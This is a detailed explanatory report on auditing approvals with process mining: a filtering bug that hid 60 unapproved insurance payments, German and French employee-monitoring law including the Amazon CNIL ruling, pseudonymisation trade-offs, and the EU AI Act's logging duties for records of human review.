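The first line, which looks like routine cleaning, removes every claim with a missing date. This correctly removes the 540 unpaid claims, but it also removes the 60 claims without approval, because they have no approval date. The second line finds no early payments among the remaining 8,400 claims, so the report concludes that the insurer approved every claim before paying it.

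Deleting the first line wouldn't fix the code, because in this software a comparison with an empty date is never true. The code has to look for missing approvals explicitly:

```
paid = cases.dropna(subset=["paid_at"])
early = paid[paid["approved_at"].isna()
             | (paid["approved_at"] > paid["paid_at"])]
```

This finds all 60, or 0.7% of the 8,460 paid claims. Other choices produce other answers from the same log:

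| Choice in the code | Claims reported as paid without approval |
|---|---|
| Leave out claims with a missing date | 0 |
| Include every paid claim | 60 |
| Count "authorise" as an approval | 25 |
| Ignore payments below €100 | 12 |
| Treat each customer as one case, so an approval of an earlier claim counts | 15 |

Some of these choices may be right for a particular insurer. But if the report contains only "Staff skipped approval in 15 claims", the reader can't tell which choice produced the number. In PMAx, the Analyst may not be able to tell either, because it works without the code and learns about a filter only if the Engineer mentions it in the description of the results.

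Human analysts make the same kinds of choices and mistakes, though a manager can usually ask them what they did. An agent also has to interpret more of the question by itself. *A Proposal For Handling Query Ambiguity For Process Mining Tasks* (Das Neves, Zerva and Gianola) points out that users who don't understand process mining often ask ambiguous questions. "Skipped approval" could mean that nobody approved a claim, that somebody approved it late, or that the wrong person did, and the agent may choose different meanings on different days.

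### Inspecting and rerunning the code

Generated code has an advantage over a model's direct answer because people can read the code and run it again. PMAx displays the code while the Engineer writes it. An analyst who clicks through menus in a process mining tool may leave a much poorer record of which filters were active.

Rerunning an analysis months later requires more than the code:

| What to keep | Why |
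|---|---|
| The final code and the settings it ran with | The agent may have written several versions before one worked |
| An unchanged copy of the log | Staff may add or correct records later |
| The versions of the software libraries | An update can change how a function works |
| The question, follow-up questions and model version | They show how the agent interpreted the request |
| The results and the finished report | A reviewer can compare the text with the figures |

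Saved code should give the same result each time, but asking the agent the same question again may produce different code. Rerunning saved code also repeats its errors, so the insurer's faulty code would return zero on every run.

A manager who can't read Python can still test the code. Somebody adds five invented claims, each with a payment but no approval, to a copy of the log, and the manager runs the saved code on that copy. The count should rise by five. Here it would stay at zero, which would show that the code can't detect missing approvals. The report could also give the number of claims before and after each filter, so that a reader who sees that only 8,400 of 9,000 claims were analysed can ask about the other 600.

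A short program may look correct but rely on a faulty library, and AI now writes some of these libraries. *Building a Process-Modeling Tool using Agentic AI* (Amyot, 2026) describes a process mining tool built largely by the coding agent Claude Code, over 65 hours and with 374 messages from a person. About 18% of those messages corrected the agent's errors, and fixes outnumbered new features by 2.3 to 1. Ordinary software also needs many fixes, so this ratio doesn't show that the finished tool is unreliable. The project also increased its automated tests from 108 to 691. Such tests matter more when no person has written, or perhaps fully read, the code.

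### Commercial tools and human judgement

Celonis, SAP Signavio and Apromore have all added AI assistants to their process mining products, according to Antonov and colleagues. Europa Press' *Celonis estrena plataforma de IA empresarial con Context Model* (2 December 2026) reported that Celonis had launched a new platform with a "Context Model", a control layer called Apollo and a family of AI models called Delphi. A launch announcement is not evidence that a product finds skipped approvals correctly. Buyers should ask whether they can see and export the query behind each figure, and should test the product on a log with planted bypasses.

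Even a correct count of skipped approvals doesn't explain why staff skipped them. In *From data to meaning* (2026), Claude and Bick, two researchers at ESCP Business School, give three possible explanations for a missing step. Somebody may have forgotten it, senior staff may have informally agreed to leave it out, or a new regulation may have made it unnecessary. The log can look the same in all three cases. The researchers worry that if AI interprets the log, nobody in the organisation will be able to judge whether its explanation is true.

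Their paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test whether people interpret logs better than current models do. A model with access to the right documents could find the new regulation, perhaps faster than an employee would. They describe an assistant that retrieves process descriptions and regulations this way, and 14 process mining experts evaluated it favourably. An informal agreement among senior staff probably isn't in any document, though, so somebody has to ask them about it.

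Claude and Bick suggest relying on AI alone when the relevant facts are in the log, one explanation is clearly the best, a mistake would do little harm, and the process resembles those the system was tested on. A monthly count of late approvals might qualify, but an accusation that an employee bypassed a control would not, because the employee could lose their job and may have an explanation that the log doesn't contain.

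## Legal limits on mining employees' records in Germany and France

An analyst needs names to find out who bypassed a control, but those names also make it possible to measure each employee's work. Suppose an insurer's log shows that K. Lind approved claims at 9:02, 9:10, 9:14 and 10:01. Although the log has no performance column, an analyst can calculate how many claims Lind approves in an hour and how often Lind disagrees with the model. The analyst can also see a 47-minute gap, when Lind may have been reading a difficult file, phoning a claimant or taking a break.

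Jans and colleagues compare an event log to a surveillance camera looking over an employee's shoulder. They suggest that deterrence may be the most important benefit of process mining, since people behave differently when they might be watched, which is why many businesses install even fake cameras. But deterrence can also distort the log. For example, a reviewer who learns that the company flags approvals given in under ten seconds can leave each file open for eleven seconds before approving it.

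Courts in Germany and France have ruled on AI tools and warehouse scanners, but apparently not yet on process mining of AI-assisted approvals. How the law applies to logs of these approvals is therefore partly an inference.

### When a German works council has to agree

Employees in many German companies elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment "intended" to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This right is called co-determination. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

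Courts read "intended" very broadly. Equipment counts if it is objectively suited to monitoring, whatever the employer plans to do with it, according to Gehrmann, Holdampf-Wendel and colleagues in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry association Bitkom. A process mining tool that reads a log containing employees' names almost certainly qualifies, even if the company only wants to find unapproved payments.

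The guide describes an exception for tools whose data the employer can't access, citing a January 2024 ruling by the Hamburg labour court about employees who used ChatGPT in a web browser. This is awkward for audits, because a company chatbot that stores every conversation with a claim number needs the council's consent, while chatbot use that leaves the employer without records can be exempt from co-determination.

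Works councils often also want rules on where the employer stores data and when it deletes them. In December 2024 a regional labour court in Hesse held that section 87(1) no. 6 doesn't let a council force such data protection rules on an employer. The two sides can still agree on them, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the same month that such agreements can't provide less protection than the GDPR requires.

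An employer that ignores the works council's co-determination rights risks having to stop the analysis. Under the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Beschluss vom 23. März 2021* (2021), a decision by Germany's highest labour court, the council can demand an end to the unlawful situation but can't use the same claim to undo its consequences. If a company had already reorganised a department after an unauthorised analysis, the council could probably stop the analysis but not reverse the reorganisation through this claim.

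### What works agreements contain

Few published works agreements seem to cover process mining specifically, so broader agreements on IT and AI are the best guide to what works councils accept. An annex to one such agreement, Universitätsklinikum Heidelberg's *Rechte/Beteiligung des Betriebsrats*, requires co-determination for additional systems, interfaces between systems and the evaluation of personal data. Copying approval records from the hospital's purchasing software into a process mining tool could involve all three. Replacing names with codes wouldn't avoid co-determination, because the annex also covers data that someone could link to a person.

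*Etablierte Strukturen nutzen, um Bots und KI zu regeln* (2023), from the union-linked Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, describes a corporate group that used its existing IT agreement to regulate bots and AI. For each new program, the employer fills in a profile that states which employees it affects, where the data go and whether staffing changes will follow. The staffing question matters for process mining because an analysis that finds an approval useless may also lead to someone losing their job.

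Gehrmann and colleagues suggest matching the procedure to the risk. The employer only has to inform the works council about a "green" system, a special AI committee approves a "yellow" one, and the company-wide works council approves a "red" one. A monthly count of missing approvals might be green, while a tool that scores individual reviewers would probably be red. Gehrmann and colleagues also advise the employer and the council to agree on what monitoring a system makes possible and how much of it the employer may use. For an approval log, the two sides could allow a search for payments without approval and forbid a ranking of employees by speed.

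Works agreements usually exclude senior executives, who may give the largest approvals. The GDPR still protects them.

### Amazon's warehouse scanners

Employees in Amazon's French warehouses carry scanners that record each item they store, move or pack. Like an event log, these records include an employee, an action and a time. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon monitored 43 quality indicators this way. Supervisors could see an employee's latest error, the time of each scan and the number of items scanned in the last hour.

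The French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million in December 2023. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains that it considered three indicators illegal and the storage of all the data for 31 days excessive. Amazon appealed to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which decided in December 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), it found the indicators lawful but not the storage, and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons:

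| Practice | CNIL | Council of State |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging an item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Illegal, because it monitors work to the nearest second | Lawful, because it looks for mistakes and doesn't dictate anyone's speed |
| Flagging a scanner that is inactive for ten minutes or more | Illegal, because employees might have to justify any interruption | Lawful, because it ignores shorter pauses |
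| Flagging interruptions of one to ten minutes | Illegal, for the same reason | Lawful, because it covers only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |
| Keeping all indicators for 31 days | Excessive | Excessive, because Amazon didn't show why it needed each one for so long |

Amazon had already responded to the first decision. SecurityWeek reported that the company would switch off the speed signal and flag inactivity only after 30 minutes.

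The court's reasoning about speed could help an insurer that wants to flag approvals given within a few seconds, because the flag is used to find missing reviews and doesn't push anyone to work faster. The argument would be much weaker if the insurer also used the times to rank its reviewers. A map of every gap in an employee's day would also be harder to defend, because the court upheld the inactivity indicators partly for their narrow scope.

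### Applying the rules to an approval log

The GDPR requires an employer to have a specific purpose and a legal basis for using personal data. For process mining, the legal basis will usually be the employer's legitimate interests. Consent is a poor alternative because employees may not feel free to refuse and can withdraw it later. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that using the data must be objectively indispensable for the purpose, so an employer that could get the same result without names shouldn't use them.

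A purpose such as "finding payments without an approval" is specific enough to test against that standard, while "improving our processes" is too vague. To find those payments, the analyst needs case numbers, steps and times, but not every employee's average speed. If a manager later wants to use the same log for appraisals, the company has to justify that new purpose separately.

The 31 days in the Amazon case aren't a general limit. Amazon wanted the data for coaching, planning and appraisals, and CNIL thought real-time data and weekly summaries would be enough for those purposes. An auditor checking last year's payments needs last year's records. An insurer could keep those records for the audit, restrict access to them, and give team leaders only weekly totals.

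Employers also have to tell employees, including temporary staff, about the analysis. Until April 2020, Amazon didn't make sure its temporary workers received the privacy policy before the scanners collected their data. An insurer that brings in agency staff to approve claims during a busy month could easily make the same mistake.

Data protection sometimes requires better records of who did what. CNIL criticised Amazon because several people shared one account for the video surveillance software, which made it harder to identify who had used the software. Shared logins also make it harder to tell from an approval log who approved what.

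Gehrmann and colleagues write that German law lets employers process emails and other electronic communications only as far as needed to transmit them, that a works agreement can't relax this rule, and that breaking it can be a crime. On that reading, a company couldn't simply search its emails for the informal approvals missing from its log.

EU rules on managing workers by software are also changing. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. The directive covers people who work through digital platforms and bans automated monitoring of their private conversations or emotional state, even with their consent. It also requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have the authority to overrule them. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked for rules on algorithmic management in other workplaces, and the European Commission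 planned to propose a law by the end of 2026.

### What pseudonyms and grouping hide

A company can reduce the intrusion by removing names from the log, but the method it chooses determines which breaches an analyst can still find. Suppose two managers, Dana and Emil, may both order goods and approve orders, but never their own. The company has paid for these three orders:

| Order | With names | With roles only | With codes |
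|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana orders, Emil approves | Manager orders, manager approves | P1 orders, P2 approves |
| 2 | Emil orders, Emil approves | Manager orders, manager approves | P2 orders, P2 approves |
| 3 | Dana orders, nobody approves | Manager orders, nobody approves | P1 orders, nobody approves |

Roles are enough to find the missing approval in order 3. But with only roles, orders 1 and 2 look identical, so nobody can tell that Emil approved his own purchase. The Eindhoven travel log has the same limitation. With codes, the self-approval is visible because P2 appears in both steps of order 2.

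The codes need to stay the same only within an order. If the software creates new ones for each order, the check on order 2 still works, but nobody can add up Emil's approvals for the month. The company can also check whether each approver is on its list of authorised people before it removes the names, and keep only the "yes" or "no".

Approvals given without real review are much harder to find when reviewers get a new code for every order. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 100 recommendations. Nine of them overturn five each, and the tenth overturns none. The team's overturn rate is 4.5%, about the same as if everyone had overturned four or five. An analyst can notice the tenth reviewer only if each reviewer keeps the same code across cases, which also makes it possible to measure that reviewer's speed and breaks.

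Codes don't make people anonymous, either. A colleague could look up order 2 in the purchasing system and find Emil's name, so the company has to replace the order numbers as well. It also shouldn't calculate the codes from staff numbers without a secret key, because anyone with a staff list could repeat the calculation and match the results.

Another option is to publish figures only for groups of at least five people. These figures can still reveal one person's record when groups overlap. If a department of six gave 12 approvals without opening the file, and a team of five within it gave 2, the sixth person gave the other 10. Minimum group sizes can also hide breaches in small offices. Requiring a minimum number of cases per route can remove the bypasses from the results, as simplifying a process map can.

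Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to a result so that including or excluding one person's data changes the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise. With a common kind of noise, the result will be within this margin of the true count 95% of the time:

margin ≈ 3 × (largest change one person could cause) / ε

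Suppose the insurer paid 60 claims without approval and sets ε to 1. Protecting claimants with one claim each gives a margin of about 3, so the published count is still useful. The margin rises to about 1,500 if the insurer wants to protect employees who may each have handled 500 claims. Counting no more than five claims per employee would reduce the margin to 15, but the insurer would miss 35 of the 40 bypasses by a single employee. Even with an accurate total, an auditor wouldn't know which claims to investigate.

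A better compromise for approvals is to search the full log in a restricted system and release only the cases that fail. The analyst would at first see codes instead of names. If a case needed an explanation, someone else could look up the name, perhaps with a works council member present. Software would still process everyone's data, but people would see far fewer names.

### What employers, unions and auditors want

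Bitkom (2023) wants co-determination under section 87(1) no. 6 to apply only when employers actually use data to monitor employees. That would spare companies negotiations over software they don't intend to use for monitoring. However, employees would have to trust the employer's promise not to monitor them, and might discover that it had been broken only after the log had recorded years of their work.

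Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* criticises process mining from the workers' side. It examines Celonis's software and argues that employers use such products to reorganise work, expand their control over employees and make automated decisions about them. A fund of the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, supported Cracked Labs. The study relies on software documentation and other company sources, which are good evidence of what the products can do but weaker evidence of how often employers use those capabilities.

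Auditors have a legitimate need for identities, because a control that requires two people works only if someone can check that two people took part. They rarely need to rank reviewers, though. Checking every case for breaches could provide the deterrent effect that Jans and colleagues value, without measuring how quickly each employee works.

Employees can also use the logs to show that an AI tool has left them less room for judgement. Suppose claim handlers used to decide 40 claims a day, spending 12 minutes on each, and changed 15% of the first assessments. After the company introduces a model, they decide 160 a day, spending 3 minutes on each, and change 2% of the model's recommendations. The lower rate could mean that the recommendations are better than the old assessments. But the workload supports the handlers' complaint that they can no longer examine each claim properly, and the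 company would find it hard to blame them personally for missing errors.

German data protection authorities similarly warn in their 2024 guidance, as quoted by Gehrmann and colleagues, that understaffing and time pressure must not lead employees to accept a machine's results unchecked. A works council could use workload figures to argue that this is happening.

A German works council may have difficulty finding out how often reviewers change a recommendation. The employer has to give the council existing documents that it needs for its work, but doesn't have to create new ones, so the council can't use this rule to demand figures that nobody has calculated. It could instead make regular team-level figures on workload and changed recommendations a condition of its consent to the process mining tool.

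## The EU AI Act's logging duties and the records each finding needs

Data protection law limits what employers may record about reviewers, while the EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to keep logs. A log that meets this requirement should show whether a model was working properly on a given day, but it may contain very little about whether anybody reviewed the model's output.

### Which systems the duties cover, and from when

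Annex III lists most of the high-risk uses that involve approvals. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among them, so a model that scores loan applicants normally falls under the duties. Purchase orders and travel expenses aren't on the list, so these articles don't require a company that lets AI approve them to log anything.

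Simple scoring software may also fall outside the Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The Polish profiling tool only added up points, so it might not have counted as AI.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days beforehand. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities, according to the amendment's preamble on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

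Older systems can stay exempt for much longer. A vendor that supplies a loan-scoring system to its first bank in November 2027 can still sell the same system to other banks in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An analyst therefore can't assume that every loan-scoring system in use after December 2027 has the required logs.

### What providers and deployers have to do

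The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops an AI system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Here the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

| Article | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, and deployer for some measures | Make effective human oversight possible |
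| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that the system be able to record events that help identify risks and major modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act doesn't specify which data to record for these purposes.

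The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares passers-by with a watchlist, and has no such list for loan decisions. A biometric system's log must record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Article 14 normally requires two people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. An analyst could check this with much the same query that auditors use to test for segregation of duties.

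Article 14 is mainly about what the people overseeing a system must be able to do. VDE, a German engineering association, explains that the provider either builds the oversight measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to carry out. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software. A bank could still give its staff a way to override the system that they never use.

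The retention rules have two limits that matter for process mining. The first is that they cover only logs that companies have "under their control". If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor may hold the only log of the scores, while the bank has only its record of the decisions.

The second is the six-month minimum. An employer that starts using a hiring model in January could delete that month's logs in July, and an analyst who arrived in December then couldn't compare the first weeks with the present. Six months isn't always enough to comply, because the period also has to suit the system's purpose. A guide from Spain's AI supervisor (AESIA, 2025) adds that financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law, which for a bank will often mean longer than six months.

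### Standards that are still drafts

Because the articles are so general, many companies will look to technical standards for the details. Following a standard can give a system a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume it meets the legal requirement. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

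| Document | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems, for use worldwide | Final draft by June |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging under the AI Act | Draft sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight under the AI Act | German comment period ended on 7 October |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published |

Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the Act. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official overview from Luxembourg, still listed both standards as under development in July.

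The European standards body CEN plans to publish its logging standard in May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. To save time, CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from that stage can then be addressed only in the next version. If the logging standard skips the vote, a comment asking for a field to record what the reviewer saw would be too late for the first edition.

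The international draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, says that logs "can include" human decisions such as approving a transaction or overriding a result. In a standard, "can" describes a possibility; a requirement would use "shall". VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises what logs must capture under an earlier version of the draft, and most of it concerns errors: codes, severity, failed operations and recovery steps. The list also includes timestamps, and user IDs "where privacy permits".

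Under the draft, human intervention is one reason to create a log entry, so a company could reasonably conclude that it needs to log overrides but not acceptances. Suppose its log has 1,000 recommendations and 10 overrides. Reviewers may have examined and accepted the other 990, or nobody may have opened them. An analyst who calculates a 99% acceptance rate from this log would count any bypassed approvals as agreement.

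Another part of the draft would require providers to explain how accurate the timestamps are, how they chose which events to log and what they left out for privacy reasons. This would help with the recording defects found in hospital logs, because an analyst could learn of many gaps before starting work.

The European draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, has a narrower aim. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Its examples of events are changes in sensor readings, accuracy, security and data quality, but its definition of an event also covers an expected change "which does not occur". That wording is useful because it fits a missing approval well, though the software can record one only if it has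 information that an approval was due.

Testing may matter more than logging. DIN's draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a section on testing for automation bias in its table of contents. If the final standard requires testing reviewers with wrong recommendations, those tests would provide evidence that ordinary logs can't supply about approvals given without real review.

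### Which records the Act requires

The table applies the Act to a high-risk system that scores loan applicants. "Open" means the answer depends on how broadly one interprets the duty to log relevant events.

| Record | Needed to detect | Under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic log of relevant events in the AI system | All three, but not enough for any | Required |
| Case number shared with the business system | All three | Open |
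| Rule that made the approval necessary, and its version | Bypassed and automated approvals | Not mentioned |
| Performer, marked as a person or software | Automated and hollowed-out approvals | Open |
| Model version | Automated and hollowed-out approvals | Open, but hard to leave out |
| Recommendation | Hollowed-out approvals | Open, but hard to leave out |
| What the reviewer saw, and when | Hollowed-out approvals | Not mentioned |
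| Decision | All three | Open |
| Changes to the recommendation or decision | Hollowed-out approvals | Open |
| Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Hollowed-out approvals | Not mentioned |

The Act doesn't name any of the last nine records for a loan system. A provider could hardly leave out the model version and the recommendation, because without them nobody could verify how the system had functioned. Whether the other open entries are required depends on what it means to monitor a system's operation. On a narrow reading, the bank monitors whether the model works. On a broad reading, a model whose output people are supposed to check works as intended only if they check it, so the bank also needs to record what they did.

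The broad reading fits better with Article 14, since a bank can't tell whether its oversight is effective without some record of it, but the draft standard's definition of traceability favors the narrow one. The duties don't apply yet, so companies have to choose a reading without a court ruling.

The gaps are understandable because the Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate products, and a vendor that sells one model to fifty banks can't know each bank's approval procedure. Only the bank can record that a refusal needed a second signature on a particular day.

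The US Food and Drug Administration's much older rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires some of the missing records. It applies to companies that keep records the agency requires, such as drug manufacturers. Their systems must keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry that an operator creates, changes or deletes, and a change must not hide the earlier value. A signed record must also display the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as "review" or "approval". These records would show who approved something and whether anyone changed it later, but not what the signer had looked at.

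### One loan under a narrow reading

Suppose a bank's procedure in January 2028 requires a loan officer to review every application that the model proposes to refuse. The vendor's log has these entries for one applicant:

| Time | Event | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:03 | Request received | Request 5f2a, all inputs present |
| 09:14:04 | Score calculated | Model 3.2, score 541, "refuse" |
| 09:14:04 | Result sent | No error |

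The bank's own system has a single row: application 7731, refused at 09:33:20, T. Berg. An authority could use the vendor's log to verify that the right model version ran on complete data without error. That would probably satisfy a narrow reading of Article 12.

The applicant then complains that nobody looked at the application. The bank first has to find the applicant's score, but the two records share no number. If the model scored several applicants that morning, the bank can only guess from the timestamps which request was for application 7731.

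Even if it guesses correctly, it can't establish much more. Berg may have made the decision, or a program may have used Berg's login. Berg could have spent the 19 or so minutes between the score and the refusal on this file or on something else. The records don't show whether Berg saw the score before deciding, or whether Berg first approved the loan before refusing it. If the bank has since rewritten its procedure, they also don't show whether the review was compulsory in January.

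A fuller log of the same case could look like this:

| Time | Event | Performer | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:04 | Score calculated | Model 3.2 | Application 7731, score 541, "refuse" |
| 09:20:10 | File opened | T. Berg (person) | Review required by rule 4, version 2; score hidden |
| 09:31:40 | First verdict | T. Berg (person) | Approve, stable income |
| 09:32:05 | Score displayed | Loan system | Application 7731, screen version 12 |
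| 09:33:20 | Final decision | T. Berg (person) | Refuse, low score |

The bank can now tell the applicant that Berg opened the file, wanted to approve the loan and refused it 75 seconds after seeing the score. The score may have led Berg to notice an overlooked debt, although the reversal looks bad for the bank. One reversal can't show whether reviewers generally defer to the model.

The bank couldn't reconstruct most of this afterwards. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission website, gives the example of a doctor who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but not what the doctor saw. Royce Priem replies that software has to capture what was on the screen, and whether the doctor could still intervene, at the time. The discussion offers opinions and no data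 on how many organisations have this problem, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

### What fuller logging costs

Storage is probably the smallest burden. If the bank handles 200,000 applications a year and saves a 500-kilobyte copy of the reviewer's screen for each, it needs 100 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Continuous screen recordings or full agent traces would need far more. According to the international draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow the AI system down.

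Staff time costs much more. If reviewers spend one minute recording their reasons for each decision, 200,000 decisions take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. More detailed forms would multiply that time. In the same online discussion, Mototsugu Shiraki proposes recording what a decision was about, what the person wanted to achieve, the limits on their authority and their reasons. Few reviewers with a queue of cases would fill in all four fields properly.

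The bank could instead ask for reasons in a random 5% of cases, which would take about 170 hours. The software should choose these cases only after the reviewer has decided, and at the same rate for acceptances and rejections. Reviewers then couldn't avoid the form by agreeing with the model.

Reviewers may still fill in the form by rote. If the form offers a list of reasons, the bank can test for this by shuffling the list. Reviewers who read the list should choose "income too low" about equally often wherever it appears. If whichever reason comes first gets 70% of the choices, reviewers are mostly clicking without reading. Free text is harder to test, and reviewers can have a chatbot write it.

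Security is a more serious objection. A copy of the screen can contain an applicant's income, debts and address, so storing it in the log creates a second place they can be stolen from. The bank could instead store the version numbers of the documents and the screen layout, but it would then have to keep the old versions and should occasionally test that it can still rebuild a screen from them.

The hardest conflict is with data minimisation, the rule that organisations should use no more personal data than they need. The amended Act explicitly leaves the GDPR unaffected, and data protection law can shorten the six-month minimum for keeping logs. A bank therefore has the strongest case for keeping records that the Act clearly requires, and needs a separate justification for the rest. The Act doesn't mention the most intrusive records, which show what a reviewer saw, when they saw it and why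 they agreed.

A works council that would refuse to allow those records for every case might accept them for a small random sample. If the bank kept full details of 2% of its 200,000 yearly decisions, it would have 4,000 cases a year, enough to estimate how often reviewers change their first verdict after seeing the score. It could delete the details once it had checked them. But the sample would usually not help an individual applicant, because there would be a 98% chance that the bank had kept only the basic record of that person's case.
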